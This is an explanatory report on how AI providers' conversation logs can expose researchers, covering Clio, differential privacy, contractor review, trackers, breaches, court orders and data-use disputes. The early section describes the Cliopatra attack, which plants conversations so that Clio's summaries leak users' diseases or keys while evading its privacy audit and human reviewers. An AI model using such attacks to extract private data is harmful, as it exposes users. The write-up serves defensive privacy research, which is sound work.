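| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The attack worked least often with Claude, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, but every answer it gave was correct. It gave only 17 answers, so its true precision could be as low as about 80 per cent.

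When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack extracted diseases from 163 clusters across the four copies, and Clio's final audit flagged none of them. The auditing model gave 58 per cent of them the top privacy rating, partly because the descriptions contained no names or places and the model treated age and gender as common information. A stronger auditing model did no better. The audit would presumably also give a high privacy rating to a description of a rare research problem, since that contains no name either.

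The attack also recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 invented coding conversations. This test is less realistic, because each conversation included an instruction for the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

The attack became much less effective as the number of other conversations grew. With Claude and five known symptoms, it gave an answer for 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 other conversations, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. In practice, the provider also takes only a sample. If it samples one conversation in a thousand, the attacker has to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the study, and the target's conversation has to be drawn too. A researcher with 500 conversations in the period has about a 40 per cent chance that at least one is drawn.

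Anthropic responded promptly to the team's report, questioning how feasible the attack was but acknowledging the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its 2026 appendix, it argues that planting conversations is possible but would take effort far out of proportion to the reward, because it announces the sampling period only after a study and people review the output. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that some groups already operate large numbers of automated accounts. They also built a version of the attack whose output looks like an ordinary request about a scientific paper, which a human reviewer could easily miss.

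Anthropic is probably right that few people would go to this trouble to learn what one scientist is doing. But keeping dates secret will protect users less as more outside groups take part, and the attack shows that several imperfect filters can all fail at once.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy replaces judgements about whether a summary looks safe with a mathematical limit, which a provider enforces by adding random noise to its results. Suppose M is the procedure that produces a report, and D and D′ are two sets of data that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible reports,

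Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any report by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise. The guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows, and the provider doesn't have to guess which details are sensitive.

Suppose each person described in a report contributes one record, and a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a certain chemist is among them. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the report can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72, which would raise them to 2.72 to 9, a probability of about 23 per cent. The rival may be more suspicious but still cannot be at all sure.

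A laboratory is different because its members work on the same thing. If either all five members or none of them are in the data, five records change together, and the odds can rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. That would take them from 1:9 to 148:9, a probability of about 94 per cent.

| People who appear together | Highest probability, starting from 10% with ε = 1 | ε needed to keep the limit at 23% |
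| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 1 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.1 |

These are upper limits, and most reports would reveal much less, but the Danish example shows that a group can stand out. A common way to make a count private at ε = 1 is to add noise that typically changes it by one or two, which is enough to hide whether one person asked about the technique. If the provider adds such noise to the 30 and the 23, the difference will still usually be between four and ten, so a reader can tell that several people in Denmark asked about it. To protect a laboratory's shared research direction, a provider would have to set ε for the whole laboratory, and the extra noise could make counts for a small field useless.

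The same calculation applies to one person with many conversations. If the guarantee covers only single conversations, a chemist with five conversations in the data has the same 94 per cent limit as the laboratory. With 200 conversations, the limit is so close to 100 per cent that it offers no protection.

### Urania and the cost in detail

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio with a differential privacy guarantee. The system adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model writes each cluster's description from those keywords alone and never sees the conversation summaries,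 so it can't leak private details from them.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions. The table gives the total privacy loss across all stages of the process, including 1 for building the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics covered |
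| --- | --- |
| No privacy limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the loosest and strictest private settings. A language model preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, but when it scored each kind separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

Even the strictest setting is quite loose. At ε = 5, a 10 per cent suspicion about a single conversation could in theory rise to 94 per cent, and at ε = 17 to near certainty. Urania also protects single conversations rather than people, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They could not tell which topics had disappeared, but small specialities seem most likely, since noise affects small counts most. That would protect the people in them but leave rare fields out of studies of how scientists use AI.

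A weak formal privacy guarantee may still help against a practical attack. Annamalai and colleagues tested the Cliopatra attack on a version of Urania that they had deliberately made easier to attack by using the list of diseases as its keywords. At ε = 25, between 15 and 51 per cent of the attack's answers were correct, compared with 100 per cent against Clio. Urania sometimes attached an unrelated disease to a cluster, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. At ε = 50, between 58 and 100 per cent of the answers were correct.

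Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) reports what people asked Google's image generator to make. *SHIP* (2026) uses Urania as a benchmark for other differentially private methods, so such methods may now improve on the poor coverage in the 2025 test.

### Summaries that stay inside the company

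All of these protections apply to what leaves the system. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the finished summaries, and the company still holds the conversations. Some employees can open a cluster to see who is in it, while an outsider who recognises the cluster has to work that out.

Clio runs in a restricted environment, and most Anthropic staff who use the results see only clusters. A small number of authorised staff can read the individual records behind them, but the clusters reach many people. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a press feature about Anthropic, describes an internal chat channel with automatic notices of what each team is doing with Clio.

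When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe how this exposed networks of automated accounts that sent similar prompts. Someone who audits Claude by sending the same test questions from several invented accounts would produce a similar pattern. Clustering could group these accounts even though each conversation might look harmless, and staff could then investigate them. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based on clusters alone, so a person would probably read some of the conversations before any ban.

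An internal summary may also describe a single person. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of their own use of Claude. Such a summary covers many conversations from one user, so requiring a minimum number of users cannot protect that person.

Clusters, like de-identified text, can also show staff where a field is going without naming anyone, and some mathematicians have complained about this possibility. If forty people have started using a new method on an old problem, the company may learn that the method looks promising months before any of them publish. Raising the minimum cluster size or adding more noise would not reliably hide that.

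## Who can read the logs of deployed services

Clio lets most of Anthropic's staff learn about customers without opening a conversation, but AI companies also pay people to read conversations in full. Trackers on chatbot web pages send pieces of conversations to advertising companies, and courts can order a provider to hand over the text. Journalists, computer scientists and judges have documented each of these practices since 2025. The cases show who could try to identify an anonymous researcher and what information they would have, though none involved such an attempt.

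### The contractors of Project Lily

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. OpenAI uses the ratings to change how ChatGPT behaves, for example so that it flatters users less. Contractors may read a whole conversation, not just one prompt. They do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through.

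Contractors may also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. For a scientist, this could reveal a subfield and a country, which together left only about 50 people in the earlier example of ten million researchers. Hiding the username does little to separate a conversation from the user's history if a summary of that history appears on the same screen.

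Contractors don't need to know who wrote a prompt to rate the reply, and few would recognise a specialist's project. But a contractor could copy a conversation out of the review software and use a search agent like the one Li tested to try to identify the writer. Cox saw leaked documents and some real prompts, so presumably at least one person with access was willing to show them to an outsider.

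Many users probably don't know that people may read their chats. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. When Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users about this, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to tell users this when it collected their conversations. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between two EU bodies, that an organisation must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient cannot tell whose data it is. So OpenAI probably cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its contractors see no names.

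### What the redaction tool removes

OpenAI has published a version of Privacy Filter, its model for removing personal details, but internally uses a fine-tuned version that may perform differently. The public version is designed to detect eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that this version found 98 per cent of the personal details in a standard benchmark.

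A tool that looks for identifying details in a long research log has many chances to miss one. If the log contains 50 such details and the tool misses each with a probability of 2 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 100 details, the chance is about 13 per cent.

More seriously for researchers, none of the eight kinds covers a research topic, method, instrument or employer. In OpenAI's example, a short business email, the tool masks the names of both correspondents, the date of a product launch, a file number, an email address and a phone number, but leaves the references to the launch and its revised timeline. If a scientist pasted in an email to a co-author, the tool would presumably remove both names and leave the description of the experiment.

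The tool is also designed to keep public information and mask only what relates to a private individual. This suits most users, who may want to discuss a politician or an author. But much of what identifies a researcher is public, including the titles of their papers, so the tool may keep the details a search agent needs to find them.

OpenAI acknowledges these limits, warning that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and mask too little in short texts, and calls it "not an anonymization tool". It also reports that a little extra training raised the model's combined score for precision and recall from 54 to 96 per cent on one specialised set of texts. This is encouraging for the version OpenAI uses internally, if the company has trained it on similar conversations. But better detection of names would leave the other clues, which were enough for search agents to identify many interviewees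 after Microsoft's tool Presidio had removed the names.

### Human review at other companies

OpenAI is not the only company that has people read conversations. The table shows what is known about four of them.

| Company | Who reads conversations | What the reader can learn about the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Hundreds of contractors | No username, but sometimes a summary of memories |
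| Anthropic | Human reviewers, for users who have switched the setting on | Anthropic says it removes account identifiers first |
| Google | Human reviewers, for some saved Gemini chats | Google's notice to users says that people review some chats |
| Meta | Contractors | Limited personal information, but more in projects on personalisation |

The Meta entry comes from a statement the company gave to Fortune (2025). Meta said it deliberately limits the personal information that contractors see, but that those who work on personalising its AI may see certain personal information. This exception makes sense because judging whether a reply suits a particular user requires knowing something about that user. The memory summaries in Project Lily may serve the same purpose.

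The companies' statements are hard to compare because each company describes its precautions in its own words. Anthropic gives the user a choice, which seems better than a help page that few people read. Removing account identifiers still leaves the text of the conversation. A researcher's university may also have a contract that rules out reviews allowed under a personal account.

OpenAI staff can also review conversations that its software detects as possibly involving dangerous behaviour, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). If the reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI may contact the police. It has to know whose account it is to make a useful report, so hiding usernames cannot protect people at this stage. Scholars who study extremist recruitment and security testers who ask about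 attacks are more likely than most users to trigger the software, though reviewers must judge that a real threat exists before OpenAI reports anyone to the police.

### How a tracker can join a conversation to a name

Parts of a conversation can also reach companies that the user has never dealt with. Many chatbot pages contain trackers, which are pieces of other companies' code that count visits, measure advertising or help the site's owner fix problems. A tracker can often read whatever is on the page, which may include a description of the user's research.

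Suppose a biochemist opens an account with a chatbot that includes a tracker from an advertising company:

1. The biochemist types an email address into the registration form. The tracker's code reads the address and sends it to the advertising company, together with the number in a cookie. A cookie is a small file that lets a company recognise the same browser later.
2. The biochemist asks how to make a certain enzyme work at low temperature. The chatbot writes a short title for the conversation, such as "Cold-active enzyme redesign", and uses it as the title of the web page.
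3. The next day, the biochemist reopens the conversation. The tracker treats this as a visit to a new page and sends the advertising company the page's title, together with the same cookie number.
4. The advertising company now has two records with the same cookie number, one containing an email address and the other a research topic. It can join them by looking up the number.

The chatbot's owner may not have intended this, since the tracker does the same thing on ordinary websites. Some chatbots send the email address as a hash, a scrambled code computed from the address. This gives little protection, because a company that already has the biochemist's address can compute its hash and see that the two match.

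### What the tracker studies found

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this kind of leak on 42 chatbot services. In May 2026 they opened test accounts, asked the same prepared questions on each type of service, and recorded everything the browser sent to other companies. Twenty-one services sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the exact text of the prompts.

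| | General chatbots | Health, legal and education services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services tested | 25 | 17 |
| Sent conversation titles to a tracker | 13 | 8 |
| Sent exact prompts to a tracker | 4 | 5 |
| Sent titles or prompts, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Sent both to the same company | 8 | 7 |

On 15 of the 21 leaking services, one company received both the conversation's subject and the user's email address. On eight of the 15, the two arrived in one request or shared an identifier such as a cookie number, which makes them easy to link. On the other seven, the company would have to link them using weaker evidence, such as the network address and browser characteristics.

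Two of the services, SciSpace and Elicit, are tools for finding and reading scientific papers. SciSpace sent titles, prompts and email addresses, linked by a shared identifier. Google, Amplitude and Intercom each received both content and identifying information from it. Elicit sent titles and email addresses to Google without a shared identifier. These findings matter more to researchers than most of the others, because a literature search often comes first in a project. A scientist who asks whether anybody has tried a new idea may reveal it to an advertising company months before telling colleagues. Bekos and colleagues notified the services, and SciSpace passed the findings to its own staff.

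The leak usually happened in ordinary use. Of nine general chatbots examined more closely, all sent the title when the user returned to an earlier conversation, and six sent the title or prompt as soon as the user submitted a question. Writesonic, a writing assistant, sent a conversation's title to Google Analytics when the user deleted the conversation. You.com put the user's prompt in the page's web address, so any tracker that recorded the address would also record the prompt.

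In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested 20 chatbots with a single prompt, "pregnancy test near me", and found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service that records what appears on a page so that the site's owner can see how people use it. The three services' privacy policies named some of the companies that received data, but not Clarity.

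Jazlan and colleagues found that Intercom, which provides Claude's customer support window, received the user's name, email address and account number as soon as the chat page loaded. It also received the page's title, which contained a word from the prompt. The user did not have to open the support window. Unlike many of the other services' privacy policies, Anthropic's lists a broad set of the outside companies on its site and the types of data it shares with them. Bekos and colleagues, who tested Claude a little later, did not count it among the services that leaked titles. Anthropic may have changed the site in between, or the results may differ because Bekos and colleagues looked for whole titles, not single words.

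An invented name and a new email address would not always keep a user anonymous. Genspark passed the user's exact prompt to Google Maps to show a map. Jazlan and colleagues point out that if the user is signed in to Google in the same browser, this could link the prompt to their Google identity. This could happen to a researcher who uses a pseudonymous chatbot account but reads their university email in another tab.

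In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine major services and found at least one advertising or tracking company on each. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies. With several providers, anyone who had a conversation's permanent web address could open it without a password. Jazlan and colleagues also found that 15 of 20 chatbots sent outside companies the conversation's web address or identifier. If the address opens without a password, any company that receives it can read the whole conversation.

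### How much the tracker studies prove

All three teams recorded what outside companies received but could not see what those companies did with it. Google or Amplitude could have linked a title to an email address, but the studies give no evidence that an employee or a program did so to find out what a particular scientist was working on. However, an advertising company has a commercial reason to link such records automatically, because the records show what a person is interested in.

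The exact numbers will change quickly. Bekos and colleagues used free accounts, browsed from the eastern United States, accepted all cookies and ran only one session for most settings. Oliveira and colleagues found that some trackers load only after a user accepts non-essential cookies, so a researcher who refuses them may reveal less. During the first part of the study by Bekos and colleagues, trackers on ChatGPT and Grok collected conversation titles, but both services later removed those trackers. ChatGPT's trackers had sent the title to Meta and the email address to Google, so neither company received both.

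The studies can also miss leaks because they record only what leaves the user's browser. Jazlan and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT sent some measurements to its own web address in a format with fields from two analytics companies, Datadog and Statsig. OpenAI could pass such data on from its own servers, and monitoring the browser would not detect it.

Jazlan and colleagues tested private or temporary chats on the seven chatbots that offered them and saw no prompts, titles, names or email addresses reach an outside company. The notices that users see when they open a private chat mostly concern storage and training, and the services hardly mention that these chats also reduce tracking. The provider still receives the prompts.

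### The Mixpanel breach

Metadata can leak without any conversation text. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to measure how people used its API website, where developers manage their accounts. In November 2025 an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included users' names and email addresses, approximate location, browser and operating system, the websites that referred them, and their user or organisation IDs. The attacker did not get any chats, prompts, passwords, payment details or government identity documents.

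Most of those affected were developers, but a limited number were ChatGPT users who had asked for help through the support site or logged in to the developer site. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published its statement the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

The name and the user number are the most important items in the list for a researcher. If a provider labelled its de-identified logs with the same user number that Mixpanel held, anybody with both datasets could restore the names without analysing writing style or using search agents. There is no sign that OpenAI has released logs labelled this way, but the breach shows why de-identified logs are safer when labelled with a random number that appears nowhere else.

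Many security testers and people who audit AI companies use the programming interface because it lets them send thousands of prompts automatically. Even without any logs, a list of account holders could show that a particular university or newspaper had an account, though not what it was testing. The breach would have exposed much less about a tester who had registered under an invented name, with an email address used for nothing else, than about one who had given real details.

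### Deletion and the New York Times case

Deleting a conversation protects the user only if the provider erases it. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025), ChatGPT conversations that users deleted used to be permanently erased within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, a court interrupted that practice by ordering OpenAI to preserve records for a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers. The order affected users who had deleted their conversations, even though they had no part in the dispute. The retention period in a company's terms therefore describes its normal practice, which a court can override while the data still exists.

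The publishers then asked for the conversations themselves, to see how ChatGPT produces text that they say infringes their copyright. Courts in the United States can order this during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations in full. The judge found that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk given a protective order that restricts what the parties may do with the evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

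OpenAI objected publicly in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). It had proposed to search the conversations and hand over only those that involved the publishers. Wang rejected this, and in December refused to reconsider the order. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decisions on 5 January 2026, as reported in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

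A *Times* spokesperson said that no user's privacy was at risk, because the conversations were anonymised and the protective order applied. The protective order is a much stronger reason than the anonymisation. The experiments with search agents suggest that some of these conversations, especially those about specialised research, would still identify the people who wrote them. But the publishers' lawyers and experts have no interest in a chemist's research, and they would risk punishment if they broke the court's order. The main danger is that somebody might steal the data or that someone with access might misuse it.

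The small size of the sample also protects individuals. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If the sample were drawn evenly from 40 billion conversations, it would contain one in every 2,000, and a researcher with 500 conversations would have about a 22 per cent chance of appearing in it. Most researchers in the sample would have only one conversation there, so a reader could not combine clues from months of work. One conversation could still identify a researcher if it contained the draft of a paper.

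In a filing of 23 October 2026, OpenAI said that its expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in a sample of 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers had other reasons to want the logs, such as seeing how people use ChatGPT to read the news, but nearly all the users whose conversations OpenAI handed over had probably done nothing relevant to the lawsuit.

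The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI infringed the publishers' copyright. In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win without a full trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). They have also asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it deleted ChatGPT logs and hid for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for the publishers' work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

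### Finding an account from a sentence

The argument over search tools matters for anonymity because OpenAI's proposal assumed that it could search millions of conversations for material connected with the publishers. A company that can do this can presumably also search for a sentence that a particular person typed. An investigator could then start with a few words and ask the provider which account they came from, which is the reverse of the problem that the experiments studied.

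Suppose a whistleblower publishes an anonymous report and a court accepts that writing it was a crime. Investigators who suspect that the author edited the text with a chatbot could ask a court to order the provider to search its logs for a distinctive paragraph and disclose the account that submitted it. The provider would not need to compare writing styles, and it would be unlikely to name the wrong person if the paragraph was long and nobody else had pasted the published text into the chatbot before the search.

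A proxy that many people share would protect the author better against such a search, because the provider would find the paragraph but could not tell who sent it. Temporary chats and early deletion would help only if the provider had erased the text before the court's order arrived.

### Requests from police and opponents in court

Government requests are still rare compared with the number of users, but they are growing. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and law enforcement in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier, according to TechSpot. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users in early 2026, so this is fewer than one account in ten million. That average understates the risk to a journalist whose source is under investigation, because the police choose their targets. The figure also excludes data disclosed in lawsuits between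 private parties, such as the publishers' case.

*The Washington Post* found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, and the real number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public. In many cases the police found the conversations on a suspect's phone and did not need to get them from the provider. A careful proxy protects a researcher's text from the company, but anyone who seizes the researcher's laptop can still read a chat history left open on it.

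Opponents in a lawsuit can get conversations too. A teenager identified in court papers only as R.K.C. sued several social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. News reports have quoted a message in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a possible settlement. A researcher's conversations might become public the same way through a patent dispute or an accusation of research misconduct. Chatbot conversations generally lack the legal protection that covers what people tell their lawyers or doctors.

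Providers sometimes contact the police themselves. In Florida, OpenAI reported a ChatGPT user who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. The FBI alerted the local police, who identified the woman and learned that the user, Darren Zhou, had been writing to her anonymously. Zhou pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. The case shows that an account can connect a named person to messages they sent anonymously elsewhere, and an account could expose a researcher who published under a pseudonym in the same way. OpenAI has not said how often it reports users to law enforcement.

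### Identity checks and pseudonymous accounts

Any of these routes leads to a name more easily if the provider has verified the user's identity. Anthropic can now ask consumer account holders for proof of identity, which an outside firm, Persona, checks. In its statement about Mixpanel, OpenAI listed government IDs among the things the attacker did not get, which suggests that OpenAI or one of its suppliers holds them for some customers.

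An identity check links a user's name to past conversations as well as future ones. Suppose a historian has used an account under an invented name for 14 months and has 300 conversations in it. If the provider asks for a passport and the historian agrees, the name applies to all 300, because the account already links them. Refusing might mean losing access to the account and the work in it. The historian could download the conversations, delete them and open a new account, but the provider might ask for a passport there too, and Pham and colleagues have shown that the new conversations may be linkable to any old ones the provider still keeps.

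The effect of an identity check depends on who keeps the documents. If Persona alone holds the passport and tells Anthropic only that the user passed, an Anthropic employee who reads the account may still not see a real name. But a court could order Persona to supply it. A thief who broke into Persona would get names but no conversations, much as the attacker at Mixpanel did.

Identity checks also affect some users more than others. The Next Web described the people affected by Anthropic's policy as flagged users. Security testers and people who study dangerous subjects are more likely to be flagged, and they often have the best reasons to use an invented name. An auditor who must show a passport to continue can no longer test how the company treats an ordinary, unknown customer. Some checks are still reasonable, because without them a provider would find it hard to keep out someone it had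 banned for trying to build a weapon.

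## Reported cases of disputed use and insider misuse

Some of the companies that hold researchers' logs now do research themselves, so a scientist's provider can also be a competitor. In September 2026, mathematicians in New York and Dresden publicly asked whether unpublished work they had shared with OpenAI's products had helped its models reach results in the same fields. OpenAI denied the most direct kinds of use, and nobody outside the company has been able to check. Two older cases, at Twitter and Google, show more clearly what an individual employee with access can do.

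### How the Navier–Stokes dispute began

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to whoever settles whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Of the official problem's four versions, A and B ask for a proof that this never happens, while C and D ask for an example in which it does and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

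Buckmaster and Alpöge were looking for blow-ups with such a force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been developing this approach for several years, and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea. Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI models to take it further and put all their drafts into Codex. Although Alpöge works for Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, Buckmaster described the project as a purely personal collaboration.

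| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 15 August | The pair find a forced blow-up for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that somebody has solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a forced blow-up for Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours |
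| 6 September | OpenAI staff speak to Buckmaster, who asks about the Codex sessions |
| 7 September | The pair publish their Euler result |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof and a statement about user data |
| 9 September | OpenAI gives *The New York Times* a stronger statement |

OpenAI says that it only later realised whom the rumour concerned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company had wanted to see whether its own model could also solve such a problem, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Buckmaster had heard a similar rumour from a colleague, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain. News of the project was spreading by word of mouth, so OpenAI could have learned without opening a log that somebody was close to a result.

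Buckmaster was more troubled by the route the model had taken. He knew of almost nobody else who was trying to solve the problem with an outside force, and he did not think a model given only the problem statement would choose this route within days. He also says OpenAI first told him the model had received only that statement. During the call it emerged that a whole team had been working on the problem and had first set the model easier problems.

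OpenAI says it gave each version of the problem to separate groups of agents. This answers much of Buckmaster's point, because the official wording of versions C and D allows a force, so some agents were bound to look for a forced blow-up. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

The methods are harder to compare. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, said that the model had solved a different version of the Euler problem by totally different means. But the model's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. Even a close similarity would be weak evidence that the model had learned from the Codex sessions, since both sides could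 have started from the same published papers.

### What OpenAI said about the Codex sessions

In the calls of 6 September, Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's staff told him it did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer, according to his statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

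In an announcement two days later, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, and that finding the proof had involved no access to "specific user data". But it said it could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had "helped improve our models", though it called this unlikely.

These two sentences are compatible because access and training are different events. Access means that a person or an agent opens the conversations while working on the problem. Training happens earlier and changes the model itself, so the model could later use something from a conversation that nobody had opened since. Bubeck's denial to reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", also does not cover training. Another OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts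 and that the model had run on high-security computers without live web access. If true, that rules out a lookup during those four days, but not the possibility that the model had been trained on the conversations.

According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI went further on 9 September, telling *The New York Times* that it could "say categorically" that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months could have affected its system, through training or otherwise. The table compares the three statements.

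| Statement | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 September, on access | Anyone looking up the pair's conversations to solve this problem | Earlier training on those conversations |
| 8 September, on de-identified data | Nothing, though it calls an influence unlikely | Training on de-identified data from any month |
| 9 September, on recent prompts | Any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts since about 9 July | His earlier prompts, and any that Alpöge sent |

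The last assurance covers roughly 9 July to 9 September 2026, which includes the pair's decisive result of 15 August and the computer check that confirmed it a week later. It leaves out about the first nine months of the project, which had lasted almost a year. It also names only Buckmaster, although he had asked about "our sessions in Codex".

By Buckmaster's account, the pair made slow progress in the earlier months, working through the literature and improving preliminary results. If those sessions reached OpenAI's training data, a model could have learned from them that forced blow-ups were a promising direction, but the sessions could not have included the proof because the pair had not yet found it. This is a much smaller worry than the one Buckmaster raised in the call, but it still matters to researchers because choosing a good direction can be a large part of the work.

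OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and that every company with a language model does the same, according to the blog post *your data never left your computer* (2026). Whether the pair's sessions were eligible for this use depends on the kind of account they had. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* explains that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' inputs or outputs by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. Buckmaster paid OpenAI out of his research funds, which a professor could use for either kind of account.

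OpenAI's word "unlikely" seems reasonable insofar as one pair's drafts are a tiny part of a large model's training data. But on a subject with little existing text, a few hundred pages of expert notes might have an unusually large effect. Without knowing which data OpenAI used, nobody can say whether there was an effect or how strong it was.

### Andreas Thom's question

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Technical University of Dresden, had asked OpenAI a similar question a few weeks earlier. On 1 August OpenAI had announced that its model Astra had settled ten open problems, including whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if reorderings of a finite list can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Astra settled the question, which had been open for about 27 years,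 by building the first group that is not sofic.

InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by The Verge, reports that OpenAI acknowledged the proof relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and Gábor Kun. Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. Thom wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, to ask whether those conversations had been in the training data or accessible to the model as it reasoned.

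Sellke answered, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom published the exchange in September, after reading OpenAI's more cautious statement about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes his complaint that OpenAI was now drawing a distinction "that its answer to me erased". Thom had asked separately about training and access, and he thought Sellke's one sentence could only be an answer about access. In hindsight, he called the answer "plainly dishonest".

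The answer may still have been correct, since OpenAI could have known something about Thom's account or the data behind Astra that justified a flat denial. But Sellke gave no reason, and the company did not explain publicly why it could be certain about one mathematician's conversations and not about another's. Thom asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for the denial, but as of 10 September it had not responded publicly to his posts, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026).

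On 29 June, about five weeks before the announcement, Thom switched off the setting that allows training on his chats. This does little to settle the question, because most of the months of discussion could have come before then. According to the headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026), opting out does not remove earlier chats that were already eligible. Thom also pointed out that users cannot audit whether the setting works.

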